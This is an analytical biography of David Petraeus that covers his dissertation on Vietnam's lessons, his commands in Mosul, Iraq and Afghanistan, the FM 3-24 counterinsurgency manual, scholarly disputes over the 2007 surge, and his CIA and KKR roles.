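# David Petraeus: His Career from West Point to the CIA and KKR, and the Disputes over His Record

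## West Point, Princeton and the lessons of Vietnam

David Howell Petraeus (born 7 November 1952) is a retired United States Army general who commanded the American-led forces in Iraq from 2007 to 2008 and in Afghanistan from 2010 to 2011. He then directed the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) until November 2012, and has worked for the investment firm KKR since 2013. Most of his reputation rests on counterinsurgency, the military, political and economic effort by a government and its allies to defeat an armed rebellion. He wrote about it in the 1980s, oversaw a new Army and Marine Corps manual on it in 2006 and then commanded two counterinsurgency wars. Such manuals are part of a military's doctrine, the official written guidance on how it fights, which determines its training and organisation.

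His main posts:

- 1974: graduates from the US Military Academy at West Point; infantry officer in Vicenza, Italy
- 1979–82: company commander and staff officer in the 24th Infantry Division, Fort Stewart, Georgia, then aide to its commander, General John Galvin
- 1982–83: student at the Army Command and General Staff College, first in his class
- 1983–87: graduate student at Princeton, then assistant professor at West Point; doctorate in 1987
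- 1987–91: military assistant to Galvin at NATO, infantry staff officer, aide to the Army chief of staff
- 1991–97: battalion commander, chief of operations for the United Nations force in Haiti (1995), brigade commander
- 1997–99: Pentagon staff, ending as executive assistant to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officer
- 2001–02: NATO force in Bosnia
- 2003–04: commander of the 101st Airborne Division in the invasion of Iraq and in Mosul
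- 2004–05: head of the command that trained Iraqi security forces
- 2005–07: commander of the Combined Arms Center, Fort Leavenworth, Kansas
- February 2007 – September 2008: commander of Multi-National Force – Iraq
- October 2008 – June 2010: head of Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East and Central Asia
- July 2010 – July 2011: commander of the International Security Assistance Force (ISAF), the NATO-led force in Afghanistan
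- September 2011 – November 2012: director of the CIA
- 2013 to today: KKR, where he is a partner and chairman of the KKR Global Institute

Petraeus served in the military for 37 years, ending with six consecutive commands, five of them in combat, according to the McCain Institute. In April 2025, KKR also made him chairman of its Middle East business.

### Education and early service

Petraeus graduated from West Point in the top 5 per cent of his class, according to AllGov. American combat troops had already left Vietnam, and Saigon fell the following year, so he joined an army of Vietnam veterans without having served in the war himself. He told Warren Wilkins in an interview for *Vietnam* magazine that as a young officer he read everything he could find about small-unit fighting in Vietnam.

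In the same interview he named Galvin as the most significant mentor of his career. He worked for Galvin in the 24th Infantry Division and later at NATO. In between, he spent the summer of 1986 working for him at US Southern Command, the headquarters for Latin America, which Galvin then led. Petraeus went to El Salvador twice that summer, when American trainers were helping the government fight an insurgency. In Haiti and Bosnia he gained more experience of operations short of full-scale war. In Bosnia he was both chief of operations for the NATO force and deputy commander of an American task force that hunted war criminals. As the journalist Nick Turse pointed out in The Nation's *The Pentagon Book Club* (2010), Petraeus did not experience combat until 2003, in Iraq. He was 50 and commanding a division.

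### The dissertation

Petraeus's 1987 Princeton dissertation, *The American Military and the Lessons of Vietnam*, concerns the advice senior officers give presidents on the use of force. He asked what lessons those officers had drawn from Vietnam, how the lessons affected their advice, whether that influence was fully warranted, and what it meant for the armed forces. He told the Academy of Achievement that he chose the subject because such advice is the most important issue a senior military leader ever faces.

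Petraeus worked from the generals' speeches, memoirs and press interviews, and from studies of decisions in which a president considered using force. His argument starts with how leaders misuse the past. *Lessons of History and Lessons of Vietnam* (1986), an article based on the same research, draws on the historian Ernest May and the political scientist Robert Jervis to describe their errors. Leaders fix on a dramatic event they lived through, usually the last war, although there is no reason to think it a better guide than earlier ones. They generalize from its outcome and ignore the circumstances that produced it. Once they believe the event is repeating itself, they notice the facts that fit and discount the others. They do this even more in a crisis, because they are short of information and fill the gaps from memory. Petraeus compared them to Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove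 lid and would never again sit on a hot one, or on a cold one either.

Petraeus found that senior officers had drawn three lessons from Vietnam: the American public would not support a long war; civilian officials responded to pressures other than battlefield conditions and might not see a war through; and military power could not solve certain kinds of problems, especially large counterinsurgencies. The retired general William Knowlton, Petraeus's father-in-law, expressed the mistrust of civilians most sharply when he told students at the Army War College, "Those who ordered the meal were not there when the waiter brought the check."

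Some of the generals did not accept this account of them. Edward Meyer, a former Army chief of staff, read a draft paper by Petraeus and a colleague and questioned whether the lessons were new. John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs until 1985, said several times that Vietnam had barely changed his views on the use of force. Petraeus reported both objections in a note. They are serious, because a study of Vietnam's influence has to show that officers thought differently before the war.

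Petraeus's next article, *Korea, the Never-Again Club, and Indochina* (1987), traces the military's caution after Vietnam back to the Korean War, whose commanders came home determined never to fight another limited land war in Asia. He wrote that this caution was not "an entirely new phenomenon", though more officers seemed to share it than before.

The article's test case is the spring of 1954, when Vietnamese communist forces were besieging a French garrison at Dien Bien Phu. Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, was open to a relief strike by up to 300 American aircraft. General Matthew Ridgway, the Army chief of staff and a former commander in Korea, firmly opposed it because he expected ground troops to follow the aircraft. In early April the Army estimated that victory would require the equivalent of seven to twelve divisions, with or without atomic weapons. President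 Eisenhower did not intervene.

Ridgway later judged that the Army's paper had played a considerable, perhaps decisive, part. Petraeus was more cautious, because Eisenhower had other reasons to hold back. Congress wanted allies in any intervention, Britain refused to join one, and France and the United States could not agree on terms. Petraeus also corrected a familiar story that a team of Army experts stopped the intervention with a report they brought back from Indochina. The team reported on 12 July, after the garrison had fallen on 7 May, and Ridgway told Petraeus by telephone in 1986 that he had received no interim report either.

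Petraeus concluded that after 1973 soldiers influenced decisions most when they opposed the use of force, as the political scientist Richard Betts had found for 1945 to 1973. The 1954 case shows why this is hard to prove, since a president who follows military advice to stay out may have been looking for reasons to stay out. In a later article, *Military Influence And the Post-Vietnam Use of Force* (1989), Petraeus wrote that the military's voice in these debates was neither the most warlike nor the most commanding, and that generals had more influence over how force was used than over whether to use it. When the historian Andrew Roberts asked him decades later for the dissertation's main conclusion, Petraeus said that the generals had been much less hawkish than the most aggressive civilians.

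### Two positions on the use of force

By then, the caution Petraeus described had become close to official policy. In his dissertation, which the Washington Post excerpted in 2007 as *The Lessons of Vietnam*, he put the officers' position as advice to a president. A president should commit troops only if really necessary, set clear and attainable military objectives, give the commander enough forces and freedom to finish quickly, and make sure the public will support the war to its end. Caspar Weinberger, Ronald Reagan's secretary of defense, announced six very similar tests in a November 1984 speech: a vital interest, a firm intention to win, clear political and military objectives, constant reassessment of the forces committed, reasonable assurance of public and congressional support, and the use of force only as a last resort.

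This caution reflected how many officers explained the American defeat. They believed that politicians had sent them to Vietnam without a clear aim and then restricted how they could fight. Some wanted nothing more to do with counterinsurgency. One who had commanded a battalion in Vietnam compared soldiers to watchdogs, to be let off the leash for a burglar and then put back, and said, "Don't ask us to be mayors or sociologists". Army leaders also built caution into the structure of the force. They wanted the active army to need the reserves for anything larger than a modest contingency, which would oblige a president to involve the public from the start.

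Petraeus granted that caution "has its virtues" but held that the lessons behind it were flawed. In the 1986 article he observed that the conditions require knowledge nobody has in advance, such as how long a war will last and whether the public will tolerate it. The conditions also conflict, since arriving early and in strength requires a quick decision, but building a national consensus first takes time. The wish to be left alone by politicians is poorly suited to counterinsurgency, where the military problem can hardly be separated from the political one.

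James Schlesinger, another former secretary of defense, raised a different objection to the conditions. He told the Senate in 1985 that strictly requiring public consensus would practically assure hostile states that they need not fear American force. Petraeus called this the most serious charge against the lessons of Vietnam and admitted that he had no ready solution.

Petraeus disagreed most firmly with officers who reasoned that an army without counterinsurgency forces could not be sent into a counterinsurgency. He replied that presidents do not wait for the right forces to exist. In 1950 the approved plan was to withdraw American troops from the Korean peninsula if the North invaded the South. Truman instead ordered them to fight, and the early defeats were largely due to their unreadiness. Petraeus added that almost all analysts thought small wars were more likely than a major battle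 in central Europe, and that the United States was already helping several governments against insurgents.

Korea is a single case, and it was a conventional war. The short, overwhelming Gulf War of 1991 then seemed to prove the other side right. But Somalia, Haiti, Bosnia, Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq followed, and Petraeus told Wilkins that before going into Afghanistan and Iraq, policymakers had not asked whether the Army was prepared for what it ended up doing there. Events supported him on that point. The historian Conrad Crane, a West Point classmate who later edited the 2006 manual, found that the Army had tried to forget counterinsurgency after Vietnam and had returned to conventional war. Its previous counterinsurgency manual dated from 1986. None of this shows that a better-prepared army would have won such wars, a separate claim that Iraq and Afghanistan would test.

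### Page 305

On 12 September 2007, the week Petraeus testified to Congress on the war in Iraq, the blogger Chris Bray posted a passage from page 305 of the dissertation under the title *Wise Words*. In it, Petraeus wrote that Vietnam left military leaders feeling that they should advise against counterinsurgencies "unless specific, perhaps unlikely, circumstances obtain". Those circumstances were public support, the promise of a quick campaign and freedom to use whatever force was necessary. By these criteria, sending American units into a counterinsurgency looked "very problematic", because support at home might run out first and the toll might damage the armed forces as a whole. The History News Network republished the passage in *David Petraeus*, under a headline that called it "his warning" and wrongly referred to counterterrorism instead of counterinsurgency.

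The passage reports what other people thought, so quoting page 305 as Petraeus's own advice against fighting insurgencies is a misreading. Its first sentence describes the feelings of "the military leadership", and the judgement in the second depends on that leadership's criteria. The 1986 article has nearly the same wording and makes the context clear. In it, Petraeus notes that some officers inferred that the Army should give counterinsurgency forces a low priority, and writes that there are "two problems with such reasoning": the Truman example and the likelihood of small wars.

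The critics still had a point, because Petraeus's two objections apply to the refusal to prepare but not to the officers' fear that a large counterinsurgency would outlast the American public's patience. Nothing in the article suggests that he thought the fear unreasonable. He wrote that in some cases it would be better to use American soldiers "in small numbers than in strength", as in El Salvador, where Congress limited the number of trainers, and he insisted that the war was the host country's to win or lose. In 2007 he was commanding the surge, which added about 30,000 American troops to a war already in its fifth year. Bray reasonably thought that a member of Congress should have asked him about the passage.

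Turse, writing in The Nation three years later, read the dissertation the opposite way, as an early complaint about the Army's aversion to counterinsurgency, a reading closer to the text. His main charge was that Petraeus doesn't mention Vietnamese civilians when assessing the war's impact. Turse contrasted this omission with Petraeus's statement that the war's psychic scars "may be deepest among the Army and Marine Corps leadership". The quotation is a little unfair, because in the full sentence Petraeus compares those two services with the rest of the American military. The omission is harder to excuse because, although a study of generals' advice to presidents need not be a history of the war, Petraeus was urging the Army to prepare for conflicts fought among civilians.

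## Iraq: Mosul, the counterinsurgency manual and the surge

### Mosul, 2003–04

In March and April 2003 Petraeus led the 101st Airborne Division from Kuwait past Baghdad to Mosul, a mostly Sunni Arab city with Kurdish and Christian minorities. Days before his soldiers took over, US special forces and Marines had killed at least 12 civilians there during two days of unrest, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ballots, Not Bullets, for Iraqi City*. Petraeus persuaded rival local leaders to join a convention in early May, where 217 delegates from the city's ethnic, religious, tribal and political groups chose a council of 23. It was the first postwar vote of its kind in a major Iraqi city, though only the delegates voted.

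The division had about 18,000 soldiers and started about 4,500 reconstruction projects, according to Frontline's *Interviews*. The Washington Institute puts the number at about 5,000 in seven months. The money came from captured Iraqi funds, which commanders could spend quickly and with little paperwork. Repairing a village school took less than $10,000. Petraeus's troops also fought, and one night they raided 35 targets at once and caught 23 of the men they wanted, firing only a shot or two. Before an operation, his staff asked whether it would remove more enemies than it created.

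In early 2004 a force built around a single brigade, with well under half the division's strength, replaced the division in Mosul. In Gwertzman and Petraeus's *101st Commander Sees ’A Lot of Reasons’ for Optimism in Iraq*, Petraeus, by then back in the United States, credited elections in the north with creating functioning local governments. That November, while American forces were attacking Fallujah, insurgents stormed Mosul's police stations and most of the police deserted.

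The journalist Thomas Ricks, in *Fiasco* (2006), thought Mosul would probably have stayed quiet if Petraeus's successor had had as many troops as Petraeus and understood counterinsurgency as well. Peter Galbraith, a former US ambassador who had advised Iraq's Kurdish leaders, blamed Petraeus. He wrote in the New York Review of Books in 2007 that Petraeus had ignored Kurdish warnings about the people he was appointing, and that his police chief later went over to the insurgents. In another account, the chief fled to Kurdish territory after repeated attempts on his life.

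Iraqi forces had also collapsed in other parts of the country that spring, so Petraeus's appointments cannot be the whole explanation. But if, as Ricks's account suggests, the police could hold the city only with a full American division beside them, Petraeus had kept order in Mosul without building a local force that could do so alone.

### The training command, 2004–05

Petraeus took over the new Multi-National Security Transition Command in June 2004, so he was responsible for training and equipping Iraqi forces nationwide by the time Mosul's police deserted. Under him, the command helped to form army divisions, including a mechanized one north of Baghdad, and to reopen staff colleges and police academies. The forces grew faster than their quality improved. In September 2007, two years after he left the command, a commission led by the retired Marine general James Jones told Congress that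 the Iraqi army lacked leaders, discipline and logistics, and that the National Police was "not viable in its current form".

The command also kept poor records. *Stabilizing Iraq* (2007), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, compared the equipment Petraeus had reported issuing by September 2005 with the command's property books.

| Item | Reported as issued | Recorded in property books | Difference |
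|---|---|---|---|
| AK-47 rifles | 185,000 | 75,000 | 110,000 |
| Pistols | 170,000 | 90,000 | 80,000 |
| Body armour | 215,000 | 80,000 | 135,000 |
| Helmets | 140,000 | 25,000 | 115,000 |

The rifles and pistols are the 190,000 weapons that later news stories called "missing." The auditors had found that paperwork was missing, which does not show how many of the weapons reached insurgents and how many went to the Iraqi units they were meant for.

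Officials from the command told GAO that they had been short of staff for months, had no working distribution network until mid-2005 and had to arm Iraqi units that were already fighting. That is a fair explanation for some of the gap in 2004, but a weaker one for 2005, because American units had been under standing orders since 2004 to record serial numbers and get signatures. The command did not set up a central record until December 2005, after Petraeus had left.

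### FM 3-24

Petraeus spent most of 2006 at Fort Leavenworth, where he and the Marine general James Amos oversaw the new counterinsurgency manual. Conrad Crane led the writing team, which included the Army officer John Nagl. Soldiers, academics, journalists and human rights advocates also contributed or commented. Petraeus was the manual's sponsor and editor more than its author. He recruited Crane, brought outside critics to a conference on the draft, reviewed the chapters and signed the foreword with Amos. The manual, U.S. Army's *Counterinsurgency* (2006), or FM 3-24, remained in force until U.S. Army's *Insurgencies and Countering Insurgencies* (2014) replaced it.

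The manual's goal is a government that people accept as legitimate. It argues that nothing else can progress until civilians are safe, so troops should protect them first. People who feel safe are more willing to help the government, and soldiers who work among them learn who the insurgents are. Good intelligence lets troops strike precisely, and each operation produces information for the next. Precision matters because killing five insurgents is a loss if the damage brings in fifty recruits. (Galvin had made the same point in 1986, using the example of 50 guerrillas killed and 200 new ones created.) The insurgents gradually lose the money, shelter and recruits they need to replace their dead. Crane's team thought cutting off this support was easier than killing every insurgent, though they expected some extremists would have to be killed or captured.

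The approach needs many soldiers. According to the U.S. Army manual, most recommendations fall between 20 and 25 counterinsurgents per 1,000 residents, with 20 often taken as the minimum. For a city of six million, roughly the size of Baghdad, the lower figure gives:

6,000,000 ÷ 1,000 × 20 = 120,000

The higher figure gives 150,000. Both totals include local soldiers and police as well as foreign troops.

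The evidence for the ratio is thin. James Quinlivan, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, popularised it in 1995 by comparing past operations, including the British campaigns in Malaya and Northern Ireland, where there were about 20 security personnel per 1,000 residents. Those cases show how many people Britain used, but not that fewer would have failed. The manual also warns that any fixed ratio depends heavily on the situation.

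### The surge

President George W. Bush announced the surge on 10 January 2007, and Petraeus took command in Iraq the next month. The 30,000 reinforcements joined roughly 155,000 foreign troops and 323,000 Iraqi soldiers and police. *A Lesson of the Iraq War and the Surge*, published by the Association of the United States Army, describes the surge as a plan to control the violence so that reconciliation could begin and a more inclusive government could form.

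Petraeus's predecessor, General George Casey, had concentrated on handing security over to Iraqi forces, and most American troops lived on large bases and patrolled in vehicles. Petraeus moved them into small outposts in the neighbourhoods, had them patrol on foot and made them responsible for protecting civilians. A few officers had already tried this, among them Colonel H.R. McMaster in Tal Afar in 2005 and Colonel Sean MacFarland in Ramadi in 2006.

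MacFarland had also made the deal that became the Sons of Iraq. In Anbar, the Sunni province west of Baghdad, al-Qaeda in Iraq had antagonised the tribes by its brutality and by taking over their smuggling. In autumn 2006 Sheikh Sattar of the Albu Risha tribe agreed to help the Americans in return for protection. The tribes' revolt against al-Qaeda, known as the Anbar Awakening, spread under Petraeus. By the end of 2007 about 100,000 men, many of them former insurgents, were working under more than 200 contracts with American officers, and each man was typically paid $300 a month. Many of the men's leaders wanted the Shiite-led government's forces kept out of their areas.

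On 10 and 11 September 2007 Petraeus told Congress that the surge was largely meeting its military objectives. Civilian deaths had fallen by more than 45 per cent across Iraq since December 2006, and by about 70 per cent in Baghdad. Monthly attacks in Anbar had dropped from about 1,350 in October 2006 to about 200 in August. He proposed withdrawing the extra brigades by the following July.

Using December 2006 as the baseline made the results look better, since sectarian killing was then near its peak and no surge brigade had yet arrived. A week before Petraeus testified, congressional auditors had reported that daily attacks on civilians were about as frequent as six months before and that Iraq's government had fully met only three of 18 political and security benchmarks. When Senator John Warner asked whether the strategy made America safer, Petraeus answered, "I don't know, actually."

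### Why did violence fall?

Later figures settled the argument over whether violence was falling. Monthly civilian deaths fell from more than 1,700 in May 2007 to around 500 in December, and American military deaths from 126 to 23. The most thorough attempt to explain the decline is Biddle, Friedman and Shapiro's *Testing the Surge* (2012). They used 193,264 military incident reports from 2004 to 2008, a separate database of civilian deaths, and interviews with 70 coalition officers. The interviews covered 22 of the 25 districts where 90 per cent of the incidents in 2006 had occurred.

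"Testing the Surge" first considered whether the violence fell because Sunnis and Shiites no longer lived side by side. Much of the violence was in Anbar, where hardly any Shiites lived. In Baghdad, the Mahdi Army, the militia of the Shiite cleric Muqtada al-Sadr, cleared mixed districts in 2006 and then pushed into solidly Sunni ones. By mid-2007 it had taken perhaps half of a Sunni area of more than 1.5 million people, so it still had many Sunni neighborhoods left to attack when the violence fell. Musings on Iraq's *Critique of “Testing The Surge,” Article Misses Major Factors That Reduced Violence* (2012) objected that the fighting in Baghdad had never been an unrelenting battle for territory. Even so, the separation of the two groups could not explain the calm in Anbar.

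In considering whether the Sunni revolt against al-Qaeda could have succeeded without the surge, Biddle and colleagues found four earlier attempts in Anbar. They judged that all four had failed, at least three of them because the rebels could not survive al-Qaeda's retaliation. In January 2006, for example, al-Qaeda bombed a police recruitment drive, killing 70 people, and by the end of the month it had murdered almost half the founding elders of the group behind the drive.

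"Testing the Surge" examined whether the surge could have worked without the Sunni revolt by comparing trends in violence in 38 areas where the date the Sons of Iraq formed was known. Violence, measured as a percentage of each area's peak, fell by an average of 2.5 percentage points a month in the three months before that date and 5.8 in the three months after. At the earlier rate, it would still have been at its mid-2006 level when the extra brigades left. The trend improved in 24 areas, which supported the view that the surge and the revolt worked together. Only three areas clearly supported the view that the surge worked alone. The other 11 were ambiguous, in some cases because the Americans had concentrated far more troops there than they could have spared elsewhere.

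One of the most striking results is that in all 19 areas where violence was still rising when the Sons of Iraq formed, the trend then reversed. But some of those reversals would have happened without the Sons of Iraq, because unusually bad months tend to be followed by better ones.

Hagan, Kaiser and colleagues objected in *Assessing the Synergy Thesis in Iraq* (2013) that the Sons of Iraq formed in all 38 areas, which left no areas without them for comparison. Only one of the 38 was in Baghdad east of the Tigris, where Sadr was strongest. Violence was already falling in eight of the 24 areas counted as supporting the synergy thesis. If those eight are no longer counted as support, the supporting share drops from 63 to 42 per cent.

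Hagan and colleagues gave more credit to the ceasefire Sadr declared at the end of August 2007. Deaths fell from 2,390 in August to 1,287 in September, and the share of Iraqis who said security in their neighbourhood had improved rose from 24 to 46 per cent in the next survey. But August is a poor starting point because its total includes the truck bombings of Yazidi villages in the north, which killed several hundred people and had nothing to do with Sadr. Sadr may have declared the ceasefire to discipline an unruly militia, or he may have feared the American troops that the Sunni deals had freed to fight him, in which case the ceasefire was partly a result of the surge.

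Jon Lindsay and Austin Long, who both worked in Anbar, went further in the same exchange and called the surge "a tragic waste of resources". They argued that the province's tribes had turned against al-Qaeda and violence had dropped before the reinforcements could make a difference. In 2005 a tribal force near the Syrian border had helped to defeat al-Qaeda there with a single Marine battalion in the area. In their view, the tribes needed American willingness to back them, along with aircraft, artillery and money. Lindsay and Long did credit Petraeus with helping to overcome Washington's reluctance to work with men who had killed Americans. This departed from his own manual, which cautioned against relying on militias.

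Their case is strong for Anbar and weaker for Baghdad. By their own account, Anbar already had five times as many conventional troops per resident as Baghdad, so events there may show only that the revolt could survive where American forces were already dense.

Researchers also disagree about when violence began to fall. Minkov and Tikuisis, in *Revisiting the 2007 Surge in Iraq*, concluded from military incident data that violence had generally peaked before the surge, while Biddle and colleagues dated the fall in total incidents to May 2007. The date depends on the measure used. In May 2007, civilian deaths were already below their late-2006 level, but American deaths reached their peak.

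The combined explanation fits the evidence better than any single cause, but it does not show that Iraq needed 30,000 more troops. Those troops and the growth of the Iraqi forces together raised the total number of American, allied and Iraqi forces by less than 15 per cent. Biddle and colleagues thought the change of methods may have mattered more than the numbers, but said they could not separate the two effects because both changes came at the same time.

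### The critics' case

Gian Gentile, an Army historian who had commanded a cavalry squadron in Baghdad in 2006, doubted that the methods had changed much. In a 2008 interview quoted by Lindsay and Long, he said that the only significant difference from 2007 onward was the use of combat outposts, whose effect people "vastly overstated". He attributed the fall in violence mainly to the deals with Sunni insurgents and Sadr's ceasefire. He thought an army that believed otherwise would expect the same tactics to succeed elsewhere, and he feared that it would neglect conventional fighting.

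Gentile was describing his own unit, and most of the officers Biddle's team interviewed served elsewhere. But other evidence suggests that the 2007 campaign was less gentle than FM 3-24 would imply. Recorded civilian deaths from American air strikes rose from 254 in 2006 to 681 in 2007.

Andrew Bacevich, a retired colonel and historian, objected to the strategy as a whole. In The American Conservative in October 2007, he argued that a general who believed he was winning would have asked for more troops to finish the job. Petraeus had instead offered a gradual withdrawal that suited both the White House and a nervous Congress. Bacevich's larger complaint was that skill at counterinsurgency let Americans argue about how to fight such wars without asking whether they should. Petraeus's answer to Warner supports him. A theatre commander does not decide whether his country goes to war, but Petraeus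 was asking Congress for more time without having worked out what the war was worth to the United States.

The historian Gregory Daddis, another retired colonel, disputes the belief that General Creighton Abrams began winning the Vietnam War after 1968 by replacing his predecessor's bad strategy with a better one. Daddis found much more continuity between the two commanders, and a South Vietnamese state too weak for any American general to fix. The story of the surge similarly credits Petraeus with replacing Casey's bad strategy with a better one. If Daddis is right, it is a mistake to expect the right American general to solve another country's civil war.

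Defenders of the surge judge it by a narrower standard. In *The Surge Revisited*, Collins (2013) called it a highly successful adaptation to a war that had changed after the bombing of a Shiite shrine at Samarra in February 2006. It did well by that standard, because the country was far less violent when Petraeus left in September 2008 than when he arrived.

### Mosul again, 2014

The last American troops left Iraq in December 2011. On 10 June 2014 the Islamic State, the successor to al-Qaeda in Iraq, captured Mosul, routing a garrison whose official strength was many times that of the attackers.

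The defeat does not show that the surge failed to reduce violence. From June 2008 to June 2011, an average of about 200 civilians died each month, roughly a tenth of the rate in late 2006. Between Petraeus's departure and the fall of the city, Prime Minister Nouri al-Maliki's government prosecuted leading Sunni politicians, gave permanent jobs to only some of the Sons of Iraq and promoted officers for loyalty. The civil war in Syria also gave the Islamic State a base across the border.

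It is much more damaging to the claim that the surge had won the war. The reconciliation that the surge was supposed to make possible never took hold, and the Sons of Iraq had made their bargain with a U.S. military that was leaving. Iraq did not meet the demanding standard in FM 3-24, which holds that victory comes only when the people's active support makes the insurgents' isolation permanent, and that no campaign can last unless the local government becomes legitimate.

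A separate dispute concerns whether a few thousand Americans could have prevented the collapse by staying. Rick Brennan argued in Foreign Affairs that they would have strengthened the Iraqi army. He cited a 2010 review by American planners, who expected that the army could not defend the country alone. *exit music*, a reply to Brennan, pointed to more confident public statements by the commanders, including Petraeus, who told Congress in 2008 that many Iraqi units were performing solidly. The rout in Mosul does not prove Petraeus wrong about the units he saw, because it came after six more years of Maliki's appointments. It does show that the units' performance beside American troops revealed little about how they would fight without them.

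## Central Command, Afghanistan and the CIA

### Central Command, 2008–10

Petraeus took over Central Command on 31 October 2008, about six weeks after leaving Baghdad. He was responsible for American military operations in 20 countries, from Egypt to Pakistan and Central Asia. The American commanders in Iraq and Afghanistan reported to him, and much of his other work was diplomacy with the region's governments and armies.

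He began by having about 200 officers, diplomats and academics under H.R. McMaster review the whole region. In September 2009 he signed a secret order allowing special operations troops to gather intelligence in both friendly and hostile countries. The New York Times disclosed the order the following May. He also promised more military aid to Yemen, whose government was fighting a branch of al-Qaeda. According to a leaked American cable, President Ali Abdullah Saleh told Petraeus at a meeting in January 2010 that he would keep passing off American air strikes as Yemeni ones.

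The largest decision of those years concerned Afghanistan, where the Taliban had been regaining ground since about 2005. General Stanley McChrystal took command of ISAF in June 2009 and warned in August that the war might become unwinnable within a year. He then asked for about 40,000 more troops, and Petraeus supported him. Vice President Joe Biden wanted a smaller force that would concentrate on al-Qaeda. Karl Eikenberry, the ambassador in Kabul and a former commander there, objected in two cables that November. He wrote that President Hamid Karzai was not an adequate partner, that more troops would make the Afghans more dependent, and that the insurgents could still shelter in Pakistan.

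On 1 December President Barack Obama announced 30,000 more troops and said they would start coming home in July 2011. The journalist Jonathan Alter reported in *The Promise* (2010) that Petraeus had assured Obama he could train the Afghan army and hand over to it within 18 months, and had agreed that nobody would suggest staying if this failed. If Alter's account is accurate, Petraeus accepted a timetable he had little reason to believe in, given that the manual FM 3-24 treats counterinsurgency as slow work.

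### Commander in Afghanistan, 2010–11

On 23 June 2010 Obama removed McChrystal, whose aides had mocked senior civilians in front of a Rolling Stone reporter, and named Petraeus to replace him. The move was formally a step down for Petraeus, from commanding forces across a region to commanding them in one country within it. Obama said that he was changing the commander and not the policy. Petraeus was the obvious choice because he had helped shape the strategy and had testified on it a week earlier, as McChrystal's superior, at the House Armed Services Committee hearing published as *Developments in Afghanistan* (2010).

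Petraeus took command on 4 July, as the last reinforcements were arriving. The following March, he told the Senate in *The Situation in Afghanistan* (2011) that ISAF had grown by more than 87,000 troops since the start of 2009 and the Afghan forces by more than 115,000. About 100,000 of the roughly 130,000 foreign troops were American. Foreign and Afghan forces together numbered a little over 400,000 in a country of about 30 million, or some 14 per 1,000 residents. FM 3-24 gave 20 as the usual minimum, so Petraeus could not protect everyone and had to choose where to put his troops.

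He put most of them in the south. American and Afghan soldiers cleared parts of Helmand Province and the districts west of Kandahar, where the Taliban movement began. They then stayed to keep the insurgents out while officials reopened markets and restored local government. In Marjah, a former Taliban and drug-trading centre in Helmand, 1,100 of 1,500 registered voters took part in a council election on 1 March 2011.

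Special operations troops hunted the commanders who might organise a Taliban return. In a typical 90-day period, they and their Afghan partners killed or captured about 360 targeted leaders. The raids, many of them at night, were the most disputed part of the campaign. Karzai demanded an end to night raids in November 2010 because they turned Afghans against the foreign troops. Alex Strick van Linschoten and Felix Kuehn, researchers who had lived in Kandahar, warned that younger and more radical men were replacing the dead commanders.

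Petraeus turned to the Afghan Local Police, which he called "a community watch with AK-47s", for villages the army could not garrison. Village councils nominated the men, Afghan intelligence vetted them, and American special forces helped to train them. By March 2011 Afghan and American officials had chosen 70 districts, with an average of 300 men each, and 26 of the units were fully operating. Karzai had feared the units would become militias and agreed to the program only after Petraeus pressed him. In September 2011 Human Rights Watch accused some units of killings, rape and land grabs.

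The local police resembled the Sons of Iraq, but they did not grow out of a revolt, and far fewer insurgents changed sides than in Iraq. Nearly 700 former Taliban had formally done so by March 2011, and another 2,000 were going through the process.

### The March 2011 testimony

Petraeus gave these figures to a Senate committee on 15 March 2011. Five days earlier, the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency had given the same committee his agency's view in *World Wide Threat Assessment* (Burgess, 2011). Burgess was also a serving general, but he was not responsible for the campaign.

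| Subject | Petraeus | Burgess |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | Taliban momentum arrested in much of the country and reversed in some important areas; progress "fragile and reversible" | Security fragile and heavily dependent on ISAF; record violence expected through 2011 |
| The south | Long-held Taliban havens cleared | Taliban under more pressure than ever, but still influential outside the towns |
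| Insurgent leaders | About 360 killed or captured in a typical 90 days | Several key leaders lost in the east, with no apparent effect on operations |
| Afghan forces | Better as well as larger, though uneven | Ahead of growth targets; quality a continuing problem, police corruption endemic |
| Former Taliban changing sides | Nearly 700, with 2,000 more in process | No notable loss of insurgent capability |

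Petraeus and Burgess largely agreed on what had happened but disagreed about how much it mattered. Petraeus focused on what his troops had done to the Taliban, and Burgess on whether the Taliban could still fight.

Other intelligence assessments were closer to Burgess's view. In joint estimates that December, the agencies judged that large parts of the country were still at risk of falling to the Taliban and that Pakistan would not stop covertly supporting the group, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. intelligence reports cast doubt on war progress in Afghanistan* (2010). Insurgent attacks rose from 22,000 in 2009 to 34,000 in 2010, according to the ISAF data in Global Issues' *Deferring to Petraeus, NIE Failed to Register Taliban Growth* (2011).

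Troops who move into insurgent territory get into more fights, so the 54 per cent increase does not prove that the campaign was failing. The surge in Iraq had also begun with heavy American losses, but violence there then fell steeply. In Afghanistan, ISAF counted only about 9 per cent fewer enemy attacks in 2011 than in 2010.

Petraeus also told senators that civilian casualties caused by ISAF and Afghan forces had fallen by just over 20 per cent in 2010, even though those forces had grown by more than 100,000. The figure came from the United Nations, and the fall was an achievement for a force on the offensive. He did not mention that the UN's count of all civilian deaths had risen 15 per cent that year, to 2,777. The UN attributed three-quarters of those deaths to the insurgents. The total rose again in 2011, to 3,021. By the standard of FM 3-24, the total matters more than the share that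 ISAF caused.

In January 2012, six months after Petraeus had left, the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, told the Senate that the Taliban had lost influence over the previous year, mainly in areas where ISAF had concentrated its surge forces, but remained resilient. His judgement, quoted by Small Wars Journal, fits most of the evidence above.

### Could it have worked?

By then those forces were leaving. In June 2011 Obama decided to withdraw 10,000 troops that year and the other 23,000 by the end of the following summer. Petraeus told the Senate the next day that this was faster than he had recommended. He has since argued that the United States took until late 2010, nine years into the war, to get the "inputs" right, by which he means troops, civilians, money and plans, and that it soon began to remove them.

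He also thinks the final withdrawal was a mistake. In a lecture at the House of Lords in September 2026, reported by The National, he said that the Western presence had shrunk to a modest and sustainable level by 2020, and that its removal was a major factor in the collapse of the Afghan forces in 2021.

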